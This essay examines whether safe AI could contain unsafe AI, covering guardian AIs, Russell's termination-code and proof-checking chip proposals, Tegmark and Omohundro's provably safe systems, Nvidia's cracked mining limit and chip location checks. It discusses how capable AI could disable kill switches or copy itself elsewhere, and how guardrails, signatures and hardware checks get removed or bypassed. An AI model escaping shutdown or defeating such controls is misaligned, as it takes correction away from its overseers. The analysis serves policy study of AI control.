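The story assumes, as dynomight does, that advanced AI is dangerous unless someone makes it safe. If so, every builder has to make their AI safe, not just the first. Regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware or mass surveillance might ensure this, but dynomight notes that knowing how to build a safe AI doesn't provide any of them, and that they may be harder to achieve.

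Another approach is to limit the damage any one system can do. dynomight borrows Bostrom's example of a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If people lived at the average density of the continental United States, about 43 per square kilometre, a large bomb that caused heavy damage within three kilometres would hit about

π × 3² × 42.9 ≈ 1,213 people.

At Manhattan's density, 670 times higher, it would hit more than 800,000. People could survive in such a world by giving up cities. dynomight doubts that anything similar would work against an AI much smarter than us, which could look for a way around each precaution.

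One reader replied that nobody can prevent harmful AI in the long run, and that restrictions mostly hold back conscientious builders. The reader would put more effort into tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials. That seems sensible for misuse people can already foresee, but it doesn't address dynomight's worry about an adversary that invents new kinds.

### Could safe AI stop unsafe AI?

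If a safe AI comes first, its owners could use it to guard against unsafe ones. But dynomight argues that many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guardian. An AI with limited abilities would lose to a more capable rival, and one that only follows orders or answers questions would lose to a rival that acts on its own. An AI with little access to the outside world could not stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

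dynomight sees three ways out. The guardian could forcibly stop anyone from building another AI, it could have such a head start that nobody ever catches up, or safety might turn out to cost nothing in effectiveness. The first would require giving one system enormous power over everyone, and the short gaps between leading models in 2026 count against the second.

The third is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from current models is mixed. Removing refusals barely changes a model's scores on general tests. But refusals can seriously hinder a defender who needs the skill they block, as Hugging Face found during its break-in. A guardian would need to understand and sometimes use attackers' methods, so its owners would have to relax the restrictions that made it safe.

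Others expect many safe systems to contain a few unsafe ones without any single guardian. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that well-behaved AIs would take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. On this view, no single safe AI would have to beat an unsafe one, because the unsafe AI would face thousands of them with far more computing power. Joshua Saxe uses the same idea to argue for giving defenders wide access to hacking models.

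How well this works depends on the type of attack. Defenders who find a software flaw first can repair it, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. Against an engineered virus, they would have to detect the outbreak, develop a treatment and deliver it to billions of people while the virus spread. Having more defenders also helps less when a single failure is catastrophic. If defenders stop 99% of attacks and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

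Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), ask whether even a friendly superintelligence would be enough to deal with one ruthless rival. They prefer to put the protection in the equipment that any AI has to use. They think a kill switch inside the AI's program is inadequate, because a sufficiently capable AI could deactivate it or run copies of itself elsewhere. They are concerned about an AI that frees itself, but a person who wanted to free it could also deactivate the switch or run copies of the AI elsewhere.

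### The termination code in every copy

Russell himself has proposed a safeguard of this kind. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that providers should be required to include an effective way to shut down their systems and all copies of them, and to use it if, for example, a system started replicating itself (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*).

That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) applied the idea to open models. He wrote that a system that crosses certain "red lines" should be shut down and taken off the market, including every copy if the system is open-source. He therefore concluded that copies must register themselves and contain termination code that a regulator can activate.

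If the termination code exists only in the program, nothing in the program could stop someone from removing it. People run a model's weights with a separate program, so if the termination code is in that program, they can run the weights with a different one. If the developer instead trains the model to stop working when it receives a signal from the regulator, somebody can probably train that behaviour out, as people do with refusals. They could remove the registration code too, so the regulator might not know that the altered copy exists.

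Russell acknowledges in the same statement that it is "trivially easy" to remove guardrails from open models, and cites the work in which Lermen and colleagues removed them from Llama 2. One reading of his demand for termination code is that developers must not publish a model unless they can meet the requirement. For now, that would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model the requirement covers. Russell accepts this kind of result in his July testimony, where he says "so be it" of providers who can't show that their systems meet safety criteria.

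The other is that something outside the program would enforce the requirement. At the end of the December statement, Russell refers to a proposal for using hardware to prevent people from accidentally or deliberately deploying unsafe AI. A chip could block any copy that lacked the termination code, including one from which someone had removed it.

### How a chip would check a program

Russell made the hardware proposal at the end of his July testimony. He argued that bad actors will deliberately deploy unsafe AI, that open-source models make this more likely, and that policing the spread of software is "essentially impossible". But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments could therefore require the hardware to check each program before running it.

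At first, the chip would check for a digital signature, as many web browsers already do. An approved developer uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the exact contents of the file. Anyone can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the key. Changing a single weight makes the old signature invalid, so a chip that required a valid signature would reject a copy of Llama with its refusals removed. It would also reject a copy that a hospital had fine-tuned for its own records, until somebody with a key signed the new version.

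A signature shows who approved a program but does not show that the program is safe. Russell would eventually replace it with a mathematical proof, using a technique called proof-carrying code that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. It has four steps:

1. Someone writes a precise rule that programs must obey.
2. The developer writes a program and a proof that it always obeys the rule.
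3. The chip checks each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid and matches the program, the chip runs it.

Suppose a simple program controls a drone's speed and must never return a speed above 20. It receives a requested speed and returns either that number or 20, whichever is smaller. The proof that it follows the rule takes one line, because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. If somebody removes the limit, a request for 30 returns 30, so the program breaks the rule and no valid proof exists. Someone who writes an unrestricted program from scratch can't produce a valid proof either.

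A machine with such a check would therefore refuse to run either a program whose safeguard had been removed or a new one built without it, provided that the rule covered the danger. Russell describes this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only software known to be safe.

In *Safe AI*, a set of slides from May 2023, Russell adds that approved software should require a machine that checks software. This would encourage people to replace their old computers, since popular programs would stop working on them. But this requirement would also be a safeguard built into the program, so someone could delete it from a copy of an approved AI model and run the copy on an old machine.

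Russell acknowledges that the whole switch would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users, but he seems not to have given up on it. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question session that January, he still favoured hardware checks and said the experts he had consulted were fairly optimistic about them.

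### Tegmark and Omohundro's larger version

Six weeks after Russell's testimony, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote in *Provably safe systems* that proof-checking hardware is probably the only guaranteed way to control AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. They would put similar checks in drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA, while Russell's testimony concentrates on computers.

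They illustrate this with a terrorist group that tries to use AI to design a virus. The data centre's chips would not run an uncertified AI, a certified AI would not produce the design, the DNA machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not spread it. The terrorists would have to defeat several checks, some of them outside the computer. But if the checks used the same flawed rule, one mistake might defeat them all.

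Tegmark and Omohundro also expect today's kind of AI to be too messy to prove things about. They suggest using a neural network, the type of program behind every large language model, to discover how to do a task. Another AI would then translate what the network had learned into ordinary code, along with a proof. People would not need to understand the proof, because checking one is much easier than finding one. One proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long.

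The prediction that AI would soon become very good at finding proofs has held up well, since AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. The translation step has gone much less well. Nobody has turned a leading language model into ordinary code that does the same work, so there is not yet any such code to prove safe.

Writing the rule may be harder still. A rule that nobody may get into a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to state precisely, and Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably suggest starting with rules like that. A rule against helping criminals is harder to state. A phishing email may look exactly like an honest one, so no proof about a program's output can establish that the output will do no harm. Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten humanity. His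 examples of red lines are narrower. They forbid an AI system to copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Even the rule against defamation depends on whether a claim is true, which a chip cannot check.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw, which a sufficiently capable AI may well find. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so either some sequence of events breaks the rule or a proof exists that none does. This is correct in principle, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or check, and a flaw may be equally hard to find. A valid proof also covers only the mathematical description of the chip. They mention an attack in which someone adds a tiny component during manufacture that later gives an attacker access, and a proof based on the original design would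 not cover that component.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The chip company Nvidia has tried to stop its customers from using a chip for one purpose. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by doing certain calculations. Nvidia wanted its new RTX 3060 card to go to gamers, so it designed the card to detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed, and sold separate cards to miners.

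The chip, the firmware stored on the card and the driver (the program that lets a computer use the card) all checked one another, so the limit did not depend on a single replaceable piece of software.

The limit lasted about three weeks. In March Nvidia published a test version of the driver that contained code its engineers had used to turn off the limit. The card accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

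In May 2021, Nvidia put a revised limit on Ethereum mining speed in more of its graphics cards. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 one program restored all of it. In September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining, so hardly anyone still had a reason to care about the limit.

This is only a partial test of Russell's idea. Nvidia's cards ran everything except what they detected as mining, so miners could look for ways to avoid detection. A chip that ran only approved programs would not have that weakness. The limit also cost miners money every day, which gave many skilled people a reason to try to get around it, but the same would be true of a limit on AI.

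The mistaken driver and a theft from Nvidia in February 2022 are more directly relevant. The driver matters because a signature check depends on the signer's judgement. In the theft, hackers who had demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit leaked two of its signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. If every AI chip in the world trusted a small set of keys, those keys would be much more valuable to steal.

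### Location checks and other controls on chips

Most current proposals ask less of a chip than Russell does. They concern where it is, which other chips it works with or how much it computes. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes several:

- **Location:** The chip proves roughly where it is, and may stop working in the wrong place.
- **Approved connections:** The chip communicates only with chips on a fixed list, which limits how many can work together.
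- **Metering:** The chip performs a certain amount of computing and then needs new permission.
- **Speed limits:** The chip runs a model no faster than a set rate.
- **Training records:** The chip produces a signed record of the code, data and computing used to train a model.

Aguirre points out that phones already have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems, and says the relevant AI chips have what a first version would need.

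A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip look farther away than it is, but to make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on another machine near the server.

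These checks are mostly meant to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips under export controls. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. In December 2025 Nvidia revealed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. Installing it was optional, so it could help an honest data centre keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler could leave it out.

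Nvidia has opposed anything stronger. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track them or turn them off. Nvidia denied that they did and argued in a blog post that hackers could exploit kill switches, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. The company also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the American government can disable.

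A location check does not show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place those chips in Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at such remote access, but it relies on legal duties instead of a check on the chip. Neither the location check nor the rule tests whether a model still has its safeguards.

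### Removing the check, or building a chip without it

A safeguard built into hardware has the same weakness, since someone could remove the check from a chip or manufacture one without it. Both are much harder to do with chips than with software, at least if the chip's design has no serious flaw.

Once one person finds a flaw in the chip's software, everybody can use it, as happened with the mining limit, whereas a physical attack has to be repeated on every chip. Tegmark and Omohundro would make physical attacks harder with sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's keys. They admit that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable chips.

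How much protection this gives depends on how many chips the attacker needs. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights. If each takes up one byte, the model would just about fit on ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small workshop might be able to tamper with ten chips. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands, and tampering with that many would be an industrial operation. Physical checks are therefore likely to be better at stopping someone from training a model from scratch than from running a copy of an existing one with its safeguards removed.

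Some governments could make advanced chips without the check, though criminals and nearly all companies could not. China already produces its own AI chips, designed by companies such as Huawei, and has little reason to add a check that another country controls. If those chips are slower, developers can use more of them to compensate. A worldwide check would therefore need at least China's agreement, and Aguirre's plan calls for the United States and China to agree first.

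Data centres already hold millions of AI chips that have no such check and will keep working for years. Every open-weight model of 2026 can run on them.

Better training methods make the old chips more useful over time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 20,000 chips for three months. If the estimate is right and the trend continues, the number of the same chips needed for an equally capable model falls quickly:

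| Years from now | Share of the original computing | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1/36 | 556 |
| 3 | 1/216 | 93 |

After three years, a group with fewer than 100 old chips could do it. The number of chips needed could fall more slowly, because researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better methods and may keep the best ones secret. But even if it fell threefold a year, it would be down to about 740 after three years.

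This is also a problem for fixed limits on computing. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training and running any model. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, governments would have to lower the cap to about 5 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. The lower cap would affect much smaller groups of chips, so enforcing it would involve many more people than the handful of large companies Aguirre has in mind. Aguirre expects the limit to need tightening and says computing could eventually become a poor measure of danger.

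Hardware checks could still delay someone from building a version without the safeguard, and may do so for longer than access controls alone. They would help most with AI more capable than any built so far, if the chips needed to build it already had the checks when somebody first tried.

### Who approves the software

If approval depends on signatures, whoever holds the signing keys decides which programs the world's best chips will run. Russell calls such licensing authorities cumbersome and potentially restrictive, and he prefers proofs partly because they do not require one. A small developer with a valid proof would not need anyone's permission.

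Somebody would still have to write the rule that programs must be proved to follow, and change it when it turned out to be wrong. A rule against breaking into computers could easily block the tools that security firms use. A government could also add rules that have nothing to do with safety, such as one against programs that encrypt messages without keeping a key for the police.

Tegmark and Omohundro would have secure hardware enforce rules about how the other rules can be changed, such as rules about voting. That protects against cheating in a vote, but not against a majority that votes for something oppressive. They also acknowledge that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its own government, in which case no amount of technical safety work would help.

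Some of their other ideas would concentrate power further. For example, chips could need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, and a regulator could stop every AI system running on those chips by no longer issuing tokens. In June 2026 the American government needed Anthropic's cooperation to take away Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and could do nothing about the open-weight models on people's own machines. If those machines had needed tokens, the government could have turned off the open-weight models too, including the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in it suffered.

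Aguirre thinks oversight could be limited to measuring the computing done by a few large companies, without access to anyone's data. That would not affect home computers and would answer many privacy objections. Making governments follow the same rules would be harder. The governments most likely to control the approvals have armies and intelligence services that want unrestricted AI, and they would probably exempt their own chips.
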